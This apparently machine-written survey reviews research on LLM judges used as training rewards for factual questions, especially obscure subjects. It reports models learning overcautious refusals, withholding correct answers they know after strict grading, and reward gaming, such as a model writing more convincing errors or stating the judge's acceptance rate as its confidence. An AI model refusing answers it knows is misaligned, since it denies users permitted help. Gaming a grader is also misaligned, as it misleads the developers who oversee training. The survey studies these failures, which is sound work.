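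Leng and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On GSM8K, this cut the average mismatch between Llama 3 8B's confidence and its accuracy by 6.4 points. But the method requires knowing which responses are good. If a judge has labelled convincing errors about obscure subjects as good, the method would teach the reward model to prefer high confidence on those errors. The researchers didn't separate their results by how well known the subjects were.

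Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, offer more direct evidence on rare knowledge, but they measure confidence as the probability a model gives to the words of its answer, which may be high even if the answer says "perhaps". They compared five models before and after post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) on 22,267 questions from PopQA and another trivia set. Wrong answers with a probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common. Qwen3 8B gave 50 of them before post-training and 1,768 after. Its confident right answers increased proportionally less, from 1,885 to 5,140, so the share of its confident answers that were wrong rose from about 3% to 26%.

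On PopQA, these errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 monthly page views. Post-training includes several steps, so comparing models before and after it doesn't show how much of the change came from a judge's labels. The chat format accounted for some of it, but with identical plain prompts, confident errors in three models were still 4 to 14 times as common after post-training. Repeated DPO on Mistral 7B also increased them, from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight. This suggests that preference training contributes to these errors, but not that judges in particular do.

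*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) likewise found that training for reward made models overconfident, while ordinary training on example answers did not. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that a reward for correctness alone left a small Qwen model overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, gave well-calibrated confidence.

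Such a reward would not be enough if a lenient judge decided the outcome. The model would minimise the squared difference by stating the probability that the judge *accepts* the answer. The invented judge in the opening section passed 56.5% of a model's answers about obscure subjects when only 30% were right. That model would get the highest reward by stating a confidence of 56.5%, which matches the judge's pass rate but is almost twice the model's true accuracy.

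## What does a model learn from a judge that rejects true answers it doubts?

The model can learn to refuse a whole kind of question, including questions it would have answered correctly. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a strict judge that rejected eleven correct answers about the capitals of former states. After training, the model answered "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions of this kind that it could answer correctly before.

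### When does answering pay?

The study covers 814 training runs. In each one, Yue and Vance trained a "student", either Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, on 750 short factual questions and tested it on about 750 others. The questions came from PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-Open. The student could answer or say "I don't know", but it could not look anything up. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering earned more on average than abstaining only when the chance of acceptance was above 50%.

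For a student that is certain to be right, s is 1 − FRR. So if a judge rejects more than half of the right answers to some kind of question, the student gets a higher reward on average for saying "I don't know" than for answering correctly.

### Why do developers make judges stricter?

The judges were open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters. They had no reference answer and returned a probability that the student's answer was correct. By default, an answer passed if that probability was above 50%. At this threshold, the judge built on Qwen3.5 9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong. It nearly always rewarded guessing, and the students trained with it never learned to abstain.

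Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold, first until the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, then until it accepted about 50% of answers, and finally about 35%. This is what happened to Llama on PopQA with the Qwen judge:

| Probability needed to pass | Judge's FRR | Judge's FAR | Student right | Student wrong | Student abstains | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
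| 50% (default) | 13% | 49% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| 79.8% (accepts as many as the key) | 26% | 18% | 68% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| 94.0% | 42% | 6% | 50% | 2% | 48% | 88% |
| 98.2% | 56% | 2% | 38% | 0.4% | 61% | 98% |
| Answer key instead of a judge | – | – | 79% | 11% | 10% | 2% |

The first increase in the judge's threshold cut wrong answers by two thirds and barely changed the student's true reward (the training reward recalculated with the correct answers, out of 100), which went from 81.7 to 81.0. But at this threshold the student already declined to name 42% of the former-state capitals it knew, although single runs ranged from 10% to 68%. At the strictest threshold, true reward fell to 69.0, below the untrained model's 80.7.

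A judge this strict can't avoid some of these false rejections. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that accepts only 35% of all answers must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58%, of the right ones, however well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. For example, the Qwen judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the threshold was 98.2%.

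The judge's lack of knowledge explains only some of its rejections of right answers. When Yue and Vance asked the Qwen judge the TriviaQA questions directly, it could answer 67–81% of those on which it had rejected a right answer at the strictest threshold. So a judge can know the answer and still not be sure enough to accept it. Krumdick and colleagues found a different problem with finance questions, where judges graded badly because they couldn't answer the questions themselves.

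Two gentler alternatives to a stricter threshold did not work well. Telling the judge to say yes only if it was certain barely reduced the share of answers it accepted, which fell to 68% for one student and 76% for the other. Yue and Vance also tried leaving the threshold alone and raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85. This avoided the extra loss of former-state capitals, but Qwen2.5 trained this way with the Qwen judge gave twice as many wrong answers as it did when trained with the answer key.

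### Twelve answers that decided a category

Only 17 of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge at its strictest threshold rejected 11 of those answers. To test how this affected Llama, Yue and Vance listed 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama had correctly named the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer for 98% of the first group and 1% of the second.

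A good part of this loss comes from strictness in general. Yue and Vance also trained students with an answer key that rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall abstention rate. The Llama students trained this way refused to answer about half of the questions about former-state capitals. The rest of the loss depends on which right answers the judge rejected.

In the cleanest test, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a grader that copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the second threshold in the table, except on the twelve answers. Llama refused to name 5% of the unseen former-state capitals it knew when the grader accepted all twelve, and 90% when the grader rejected all twelve. They ran each version only three times, but the results don't overlap (0–13% and 79–100%).

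The 50% rule helps explain why the effect is so sharp. One strict judge, built on OLMo 2, rejected 84% of the correct former-state capitals that Llama gave, but only 46% of the correct present-day ones. The first figure is above half and the second is below, and the judge's students refused 89% and 5% respectively. But the rule can't be the whole explanation. In a stricter version of the twelve-answer test, Llama refused 31% of the capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve, and 85% when it rejected four, even though eight accepted answers out of twelve should have made answering worthwhile. Yue and Vance also found that a formula based on expected reward did not account for the differences between judges.

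The Qwen judge's strictest students still knew most of the capitals they had refused to name. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the students named 94% of those capitals correctly.

A developer watching the usual refusal rates would have missed the loss. Across the three question sets, students of strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and students of equally strict random graders refused 26.6. In the test with the Qwen judge's copied verdicts, the students that had stopped giving the former-state capitals abstained on fewer ordinary PopQA questions than the others did (6% against 8%). A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss. Because the judges doubt many of the same answers, the panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and its students refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known.

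### Do wrongly accepted answers spread too?

A student model learns to give wrong answers that its own judge accepts, but this mostly doesn't carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, about 9% as large. If a judge accepts "Olomouc" as one botanist's birthplace, the student will probably memorise that answer for that botanist and little else.

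Errors that follow a pattern spread further. About 26% of the effect carried over when the wrong answers were ones that all the judges tended to accept, and 67% when a grader rewarded wrong answers for being long. On NQ-Open, students also became more willing to answer new questions of the kind where their own judge would have accepted a wrong answer. A judge that readily accepts wrong answers about minor historical figures might therefore teach a model to guess about such people, even if the specific false answers don't carry over to other questions.

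A grader's *correct* knowledge has just as little effect on a student's answers to new questions. Yue and Vance trained students with three different graders: the answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a judge that saw the reference answer. They compared each student with its untrained version, which answered every question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least. The trained students' average scores ranged from 0.8 points below the untrained versions' scores to 1.0 point above them. The graders' knowledge led to about one extra corrected answer per hundred new questions.

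Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that training models with the method from *TruthRL* made them no better at selecting which answers to withhold. They compared the trained models with filters that withhold an untrained model's least certain answers. When the trained models and the best filter withheld the same number of answers, 84.3% and 84.6% of those answers, respectively, would have been wrong.

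It did improve the answers themselves, adding a net 5 or so correct answers per 100 questions answered. This is more than Yue and Vance found, perhaps because they penalised students for moving away from the untrained model. Without that penalty, 22–94% of the answers to new questions changed, compared with 8–17% with it. But in two runs with a lenient judge, Llama's accuracy fell by half.

### Do false rejections always teach refusal?

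When a model earns nothing by abstaining, false rejections may only slow its learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers written in a certain format. The models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as models trained with a perfect checker.

Two differences explain why former-state capitals turned out worse. A model can change the format of its answer but not the subject of the question, and abstaining had a guaranteed reward. If a grader rejects every answer to a question and there is no reward for abstaining, all the answers score 0 and GRPO gets no training signal. If one of the sampled replies is "I don't know" and scores 0.5, it beats the rejected answers and the model learns to repeat it.

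*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, explains that when a judge's errors are random, comparing answers within a group leaves a signal proportional to 1 − FAR − FRR, where FAR is the false acceptance rate and FRR is the false rejection rate. Random false rejections therefore weaken the signal for right answers over wrong ones without reversing it. But they also lower the average reward for a right answer, while the reward for abstaining stays fixed at 0.5, so they can still push a model towards abstaining.

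Answer keys can cause this too. Grading with the NQ-Open key relies on matching text, and it rejected 37–39% of the answers that Yue and Vance counted as right in their audit. These rejections fell on all kinds of questions, so the models learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and in four of six runs Qwen2.5 answered "I don't know" to every question.

*TruthRL* used an equivalent reward (1, 0 and −1 for right, abstaining and wrong) and had a similar failure when its researchers replaced an LLM judge with a simple rule-based checker. The model got 3.6% of questions wrong and scored −3.6 (right minus wrong), which implies that it got none right and abstained on the other 96%. With the LLM judge, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong. The judge had the reference answer, so this doesn't show that a judge working from memory would do as well. Rule-based checkers reject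 many correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the mathematics responses one such checker marked wrong were right, mainly because the response or the reference contained ordinary words.

A model can also learn to refuse too much even when the grader makes no errors. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average.

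Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering a question from a group it knew well fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the refusals had evidently spread from the hard questions. A larger model recovered on most of the known questions, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

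This matters for obscure subjects because they are an obvious source of questions that a model usually gets wrong. A developer who adds many such questions to the training data could make a model too cautious on other subjects, even with a perfect answer key. But this effect doesn't explain the results of the twelve-answer test, because both versions used the same questions.

### Rewarding the model's own majority answer

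Since so little of a grader's knowledge carried over to new questions, Yue and Vance tried a grader with no knowledge of its own. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, the grader rewarded that answer during training. Otherwise it rewarded only "I don't know". The answer key stayed fixed, so the student could not increase its reward by writing more convincing errors, which Zhou's model had done when it trained on its own verdicts.

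Over six combinations of student and question set, this method scored an average of 0.2 points below the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The students refused to name 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the capitals of former states they had known, compared with 82% and 98% for students of the strictest Qwen judge. Students of better-informed graders still scored higher, by an average of 2.0 points with Sonnet and 3.1 points with the judge that had the reference answer.

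The method fails when a student is consistently wrong. On TriviaQA, answers that Qwen2.5 gave in 20 to 25 of its 32 samples were right only 47% of the time, so rewarding them taught it to guess. It abstained on just 12% of new questions and scored 3.4 points lower than when trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed this, but the researchers needed correct answers to discover that the threshold was too low. Even 100 labelled questions gave only a rough estimate of where to set it. Requiring all 32 samples to agree isn't a safe default either, because students trained that way on PopQA refused to answer 24% (Qwen) and 59% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals.

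*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) also rewards agreement among a model's own answers, but samples those answers during training. In principle, a model could raise its reward by giving more uniform answers, even if they were no more accurate.

### What happens with rarer subjects?

All the PopQA training questions were about the best-known subjects in that set, with a median of 63,633 on its popularity measure. The former states were therefore a category the judges doubted within a collection of famous subjects. Nobody in this study trained a model on obscure ones. But Yue and Vance did test the trained students on 2,569 other PopQA questions, with a median popularity of 683. These are the true rewards on both sets:

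| Trained with | Qwen2.5: best-known | Qwen2.5: wider range | Llama: best-known | Llama: wider range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 65.3 | 40.1 | 80.7 | 32.6 |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 50.0 | 83.7 | 48.6 |
| Own majority answer | 71.2 | 49.5 | 82.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen judge, default threshold | 65.5 | 34.3 | 81.7 | 31.1 |

Llama scored 2 points lower on the best-known subjects when trained with the lenient judge than with the answer key, and 17.5 points lower on the wider range. The wider-range scores are probably a little low, because only the answer key decided what was right there. That affects every row, so it is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A student that never learned to abstain does much more harm on questions it usually gets wrong.

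A model that says "I don't know" to everything scores 50, as much as the best students in the wider-range columns, so an average score on rarer subjects can't show whether a model still gives the few answers it knows. Students of strict judges stopped giving some of these answers. On questions of the form "In what country is X?" that Llama had consistently answered correctly, students of the strictest judges refused 83%, compared with 42% for students of equally strict random graders and 3% for students of the answer key. When the judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, their students refused hardly any more of these questions than students of random graders did.

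An earlier test used present-day places with a median popularity of 1,345. Among students trained with the strictest Qwen judge, Qwen students refused to name 61% of the capitals they knew, and Llama students refused 80%. With random rejections, the figures were 17% and 63%, so most of Llama's loss would have happened with any equally strict grader.

These results make it likely that a strict judge can teach a model to withhold correct answers about little-known subjects. They don't show how large the effect would be if the training questions were obscure too. The judge might reject more right answers, but the model would know fewer of them, and abstaining would more often be the right choice. The results also don't show whether a model would treat obscure subjects as a category, as it did former states. This is at least possible, since Kang and colleagues' reward models learned to mark down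 unfamiliar answers as a group.

The effects may also differ in larger models and longer answers. Three smaller student models showed the same pattern more weakly. Yue and Vance tried to set up a test with open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any one category, so they did not train any models for that test.

They recommend checking a judge before training by counting how many of the model's consistent answers it rejects in each category. But a check based on famous subjects can miss the problem. Questions about capitals had the lowest rejection rate of the ten categories in training, 18%, because most concerned familiar countries. On the wider range of places, Llama models trained with the strictest judges refused to answer 87% of the capital questions they had consistently answered correctly.

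## How can a judge be made to check claims it does not know?

A judge can check a claim it doesn't know only if it gets the missing information from somewhere else. A correct reference answer works best for questions with a single answer, and the relevant source text works for most others. Telling the judge to think harder or adding more judges helps much less. Judges need these remedies for obscure subjects, but little information exists about such subjects, so most of the remedies become weaker or more expensive.

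### Showing the judge the answer or the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept the judge the same and varied what it saw. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 500 pairs of answers to factual questions, each with one right answer and one made-up answer. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of right answers accepted, so chance is 0.5.

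| Shown with the question and answer | Balanced accuracy | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.645 | about 17% | 54% |
| Relevant knowledge | 0.852 | 15% | 15% |
| Reference answer | 0.919 | 12% | 4% |

(The 17% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.) Almost all of the improvement came from rejecting fewer right answers. Without help, the judge was too strict, as Claude was with the solar cell questions. It accepted only about one wrong answer in six but rejected more than half of the right ones.

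Seeing the question seems to have caused the strictness. When the judge saw only the answer, it rejected 20% of correct answers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompted the judge to think of its own answer and reject anything else. This explanation isn't certain, because the two prompts also differed in wording. But it fits the earlier evidence that committing to an answer first helps only a judge that gets the answer right.

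A reference helps partly because a right answer usually repeats it, so the judge can match the two. On wrong answers, the reference did only slightly better than the background knowledge.

References can do harm when many different answers are acceptable. In another test, the judge looked for errors in 632 sentences from news summaries, with a human-written summary of the same article as the reference.

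| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Two good summaries of an article can include different facts. The judge apparently treated a true sentence as unsupported if the reference left that fact out, even when it could have confirmed the fact in the article. GPT-4o made a similar mistake in *Beyond Case Law*, where it treated the fire agency's replies as complete. A reference biography of a little-known botanist could cause the same problem, so a developer should use a reference answer to check her birthplace but source documents to check an account of her life.

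The judge can work from a small part of the source. When it saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as with the whole source, with slightly more false alarms. The source's relevance matters more than its completeness. With a source for a different question, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. A search that returns the wrong page can therefore cause more false alarms than no search.

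A stronger judge didn't make up for a missing source. On 1,100 claims about documents, three judges ranging from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4.8 had a balanced accuracy of 0.565–0.587 without the document and 0.775–0.795 with it. Few of these claims can be settled from general knowledge, though, so the result doesn't rule out that stronger models know more about obscure subjects.

For obscure subjects, the difficulty is getting a reference or source at all. Experts took about an hour to prepare each of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions, for example. One small advantage is that judges seem less inclined to overrule a reference that names somebody obscure.

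### Checklists and knowledge-based rubrics

When a question has no single right answer, an expert can list the facts that a good answer must contain. The essay *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* calls these facts "nuggets". Experts decide which nuggets are essential, and the judge model only has to check whether the answer contains them. According to the essay, this safeguard works only if the nuggets aren't AI-generated, because a model that writes the checklist and then grades with it may have the same blind spots in both tasks.

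A checklist of required facts suits obscure subjects because matching text requires much less knowledge than judging truth. But it covers only what an answer should include. A biography could contain all five required facts and three invented ones, and the judge would give it full marks unless the judge also checked the other claims.

Another approach is to have the judge write down what it knows before it grades. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) call their version MERG. The judge states relevant knowledge about the task, lists biases it might fall into, writes a rubric for the task and then scores the answer. They tested MERG with Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on writing tasks in English and Chinese.

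In one example, a model wrote a pitch for a Chinese start-up offering for-profit after-school tutoring, which China had banned in 2021. With an ordinary rubric, Claude gave the pitch 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9. With MERG, Claude recalled the ban and lowered its score to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7. Gemini still gave 9.9 and praised the pitch for turning policy constraints into an advantage.

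Overall, MERG made the judges agree less. In the two main comparisons, the average correlation between their scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43 and from 0.67 to 0.53. But the correlation rose by 0.22 on education tasks and 0.27 on academic ones, which Song and colleagues attribute to shared professional standards. They had no human ratings, so they can't say whether the new scores were more accurate.

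**MERG can help a judge use a fact it already knows, but it can't supply one the judge never learned.** Claude evidently knew about the tutoring ban. But a judge asked to write down what it knows about an obscure botanist may invent something, as o1 did with little-known people in *CoLoTa*, and then mark answers against that invention.

### Letting the judge search

Search can bring in facts that the judge doesn't have. Many current systems build on SAFE, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. It has five steps:

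1. Split the answer into single facts.
2. Rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Drop facts that aren't relevant to the question.
4. Write search queries for each remaining fact and run them on Google.
5. Decide whether the results support the fact.

Searching the whole web avoids a weakness of FActScore, which can miss a fact that isn't on the one page it checks, as happened with Zamfir Arbore's newspaper job. But it takes a lot of work. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) points out that a long answer can contain hundreds of facts, each of which has to go through several steps.

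In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) measured how much search helps judges. They generated pairs of long factual answers, inserted errors into one answer in each pair, and asked judges to pick the better one. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without search and 81% with it. With a more detailed prompt that also asked it to write its own answer, the figures were 78% and 80%.

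Search therefore added little once the prompt was good, probably because GPT-4o already knew enough to spot many of the errors. It might add more on obscure subjects, but Findeis and colleagues didn't sort their questions by how well known the subjects were. On this task, a judge with search did at least as well as three non-expert annotators, who were right 77% of the time when they chose an answer and called 18% of the pairs ties.

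Some newer systems save money by searching only when the judge is unsure. *EAVer* (2026) has the judge rate its confidence in each claim and groups the claims by subject. It searches for information on a subject only if the judge has medium or low confidence in at least one claim about it. This is sensible for well-known subjects such as Paris, but it can leave a confident false belief about an obscure person unchecked. The invented names in *When the Text Is Silent* showed that models have such beliefs. A developer could reduce the risk by always running a search when the subject has few page views.

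A judge can also misread the evidence it finds. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster model for checking claims against search results, gave the wrong verdict about 8.5% of the time when people checked its work. The errors often occurred when the evidence matched a claim only partly or concerned a similar entity from another time or place. Claims about people with namesakes, such as Dick Hanley, are particularly at risk of being misjudged.

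The choice of search tool matters too. *With Argus Eyes* describes earlier findings that neural search tools, which match texts by meaning, did far worse on simple questions about entities than BM25, an older keyword method. An unusual name is a good keyword even if it wasn't in the neural tool's training data.

### What if there is little to find?

Even a perfect search can't return a page that doesn't exist. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, show how quickly the evidence runs out. They had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and continuing with the subjects that each article linked to. GPT-4.1 nano then took up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia page. This table covers articles at different numbers of links from the first one:

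| Links from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The claims columns cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia page. For 433 subjects without one, the researchers searched 133 vetted websites and found nothing usable about 28% of the subjects. For the rest, what they found left 42% of the claims undecided.

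Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't make more false claims about more distant subjects, and that the evaluation can't verify what the model knows. The figures don't establish this, because nobody knows how many of the undecided claims are true. Even if every "supported" and "refuted" verdict is correct, the share of true claims at six links could be anywhere from 56% to 99%.

A judge with only two verdicts hides this uncertainty. It reports 56% accuracy if it fails every claim without support, and 99% if it passes every claim that no source contradicts. The first rule would reject many true claims about obscure subjects, while the second would accept almost any invented claim. With a third verdict, "not enough evidence", a developer could at least see how much the judge couldn't check, and could leave those claims out during training instead of rewarding or penalising them.

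In many languages, evidence is also harder to find. *FactNet* (2026) measured how well a system retrieved evidence for claims. The system scored 72.3 out of 100 on a standard fact-checking test, 54.2 in the paper's second tier of languages and 38.1 in its third. Replacing ordinary Wikipedia passages with a multilingual store of individual facts helped the third tier most, raising its score to 47.3. But rare entities missing from the store caused 27% of the remaining errors.

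*UrduFactCheck* (2025) searches in Urdu first and, if that finds too little, translates the query and searches in English, because reliable Urdu pages are scarce. This finds more and better evidence, but the meaning can change in translation. The English search also helps only if someone has written about the subject in English, so it is likely to help with a medical claim but less so with a claim about a village custom.

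Finding the evidence may not be enough either. In *AfrIFact* (2026), a test of fact-checking in African languages, giving models the relevant evidence didn't consistently improve their accuracy. Many did little better than chance until they saw worked examples, which raised some scores by up to 43 points. GPT-5.2 did much better than the other models in every setting, so their errors probably came from trouble with the task or the languages rather than a lack of evidence.

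### Do more judges help?

Adding judges is easier than finding evidence, but a majority vote corrects only the errors that a minority of the judges make.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs of responses with trusted labels, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

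n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which comes to about 3.5 here. Adding more judges of the same kind would bring little, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.9, however many judges there are.

The most accurate judges shared the most errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much, because errors correlated about as strongly across companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Strong and weak judges shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07.

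Greater independence doesn't always make a panel more accurate, however. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any reasoning. They collected 84 of each model's most confident errors, on tasks such as grading essays and rating dialogue, and compared them with three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The LLM judges repeated the first model's wrong verdict 242 times out of 252 (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. They repeated the second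 model's wrong verdict 218 times (87%), compared with an expected 48%.

Some of these verdicts may not be wrong. On tasks with several human raters, the raters disagreed about 62 of the first model's 72 confident errors. A panel's median verdict never did significantly better than the most accurate single judge. When the second judge was one of the three, sending it only the uncertain verdicts gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

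Neither study sorted its items by how well known the subject was. If the judges on a panel each guess a different birthplace for an obscure person, their disagreement may at least show that none of them knows it. A panel won't show this if its judges share a mistaken belief or the same doubts, as Yue and Vance found with their panel of five. Polling one model many times has the same weakness.

### Correcting the score with human labels

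A developer who only needs an accurate benchmark score doesn't have to fix the judge. People can label a random sample of the answers, and the developer can use the sample to correct the judge's average:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled answers

In the opening section's invented example, human verdicts on the obscure claims would average about 26.5 points lower than the judge's, which would correct the 56.5% score to about 30%. A sample that mixed familiar and obscure claims would correct only the overall average.

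Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many human labels a judge can save in this way. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, then even the best unbiased method needs at least a share

1 − r²

of the labels that people would need without a judge. They proved that r² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives right answers. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of labels. In their experiments, savings were often much smaller. They exceeded half mainly when a top model judged a far weaker one. Larger savings are also possible when checking is much easier than answering.

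This limit doesn't strictly apply to the invented judge, which agrees with the truth more often than the model is right. But the formula still shows that the judge saves the most human work on familiar claims, which people can check most easily anyway. On those claims, r² is 0.73, so the developer needs only 27% as many labels. On obscure claims, r² falls to 0.26, and the developer needs 74% as many.

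A judge's error rates differ between subjects, so it makes sense to estimate them separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping each error rate within a range that is plausible given the labelled answers. Doing this separately for answers grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and helped most when there were few labels. For obscure knowledge, grouping by page views or language would be safer, since a judge can be confident about something it doesn't know.

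### How many labels does it take?

Suppose a developer thinks a judge's FAR on obscure claims is about 40% and wants to measure it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of wrong claims needed is

1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² ≈ 92

The developer can't tell in advance which claims are wrong, so people have to label claims until they find enough wrong ones. If 70% of obscure claims are wrong, they have to label about 132 obscure claims to find 92 wrong ones. If only a tenth of all claims are obscure and the developer picks claims at random, they have to label about 1,320. Sorting the claims by page views first would save about nine tenths of that work. Halving the margin to 5 points would take four times as many labels.

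The margin of error also depends on how the developer uses those 132 labels. Counting the claims that people marked correct would give the model's accuracy to within about 8 points. Using the labels to estimate the judge's FAR and FRR, and then correcting the judge's score with the formula in the opening section, would widen the margin to about 13 points, because the formula magnifies small errors in the two rates when the judge is poor. The best combination of human and judge verdicts would have a margin of just under 7 points, slightly better than using the human labels alone.

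All of this assumes that the human labels are right. If people mark every undocumented claim as false, the correction will carry their mistake into the score. The labellers need either expertise in the subject or the option to say they can't tell.

Correcting an average score also does not change the individual verdicts, so a developer could publish an accurate benchmark score and still train a model on thousands of wrongly accepted claims. For training, the judge needs evidence about each claim, and the developer has to decide what to do with claims that have no evidence.
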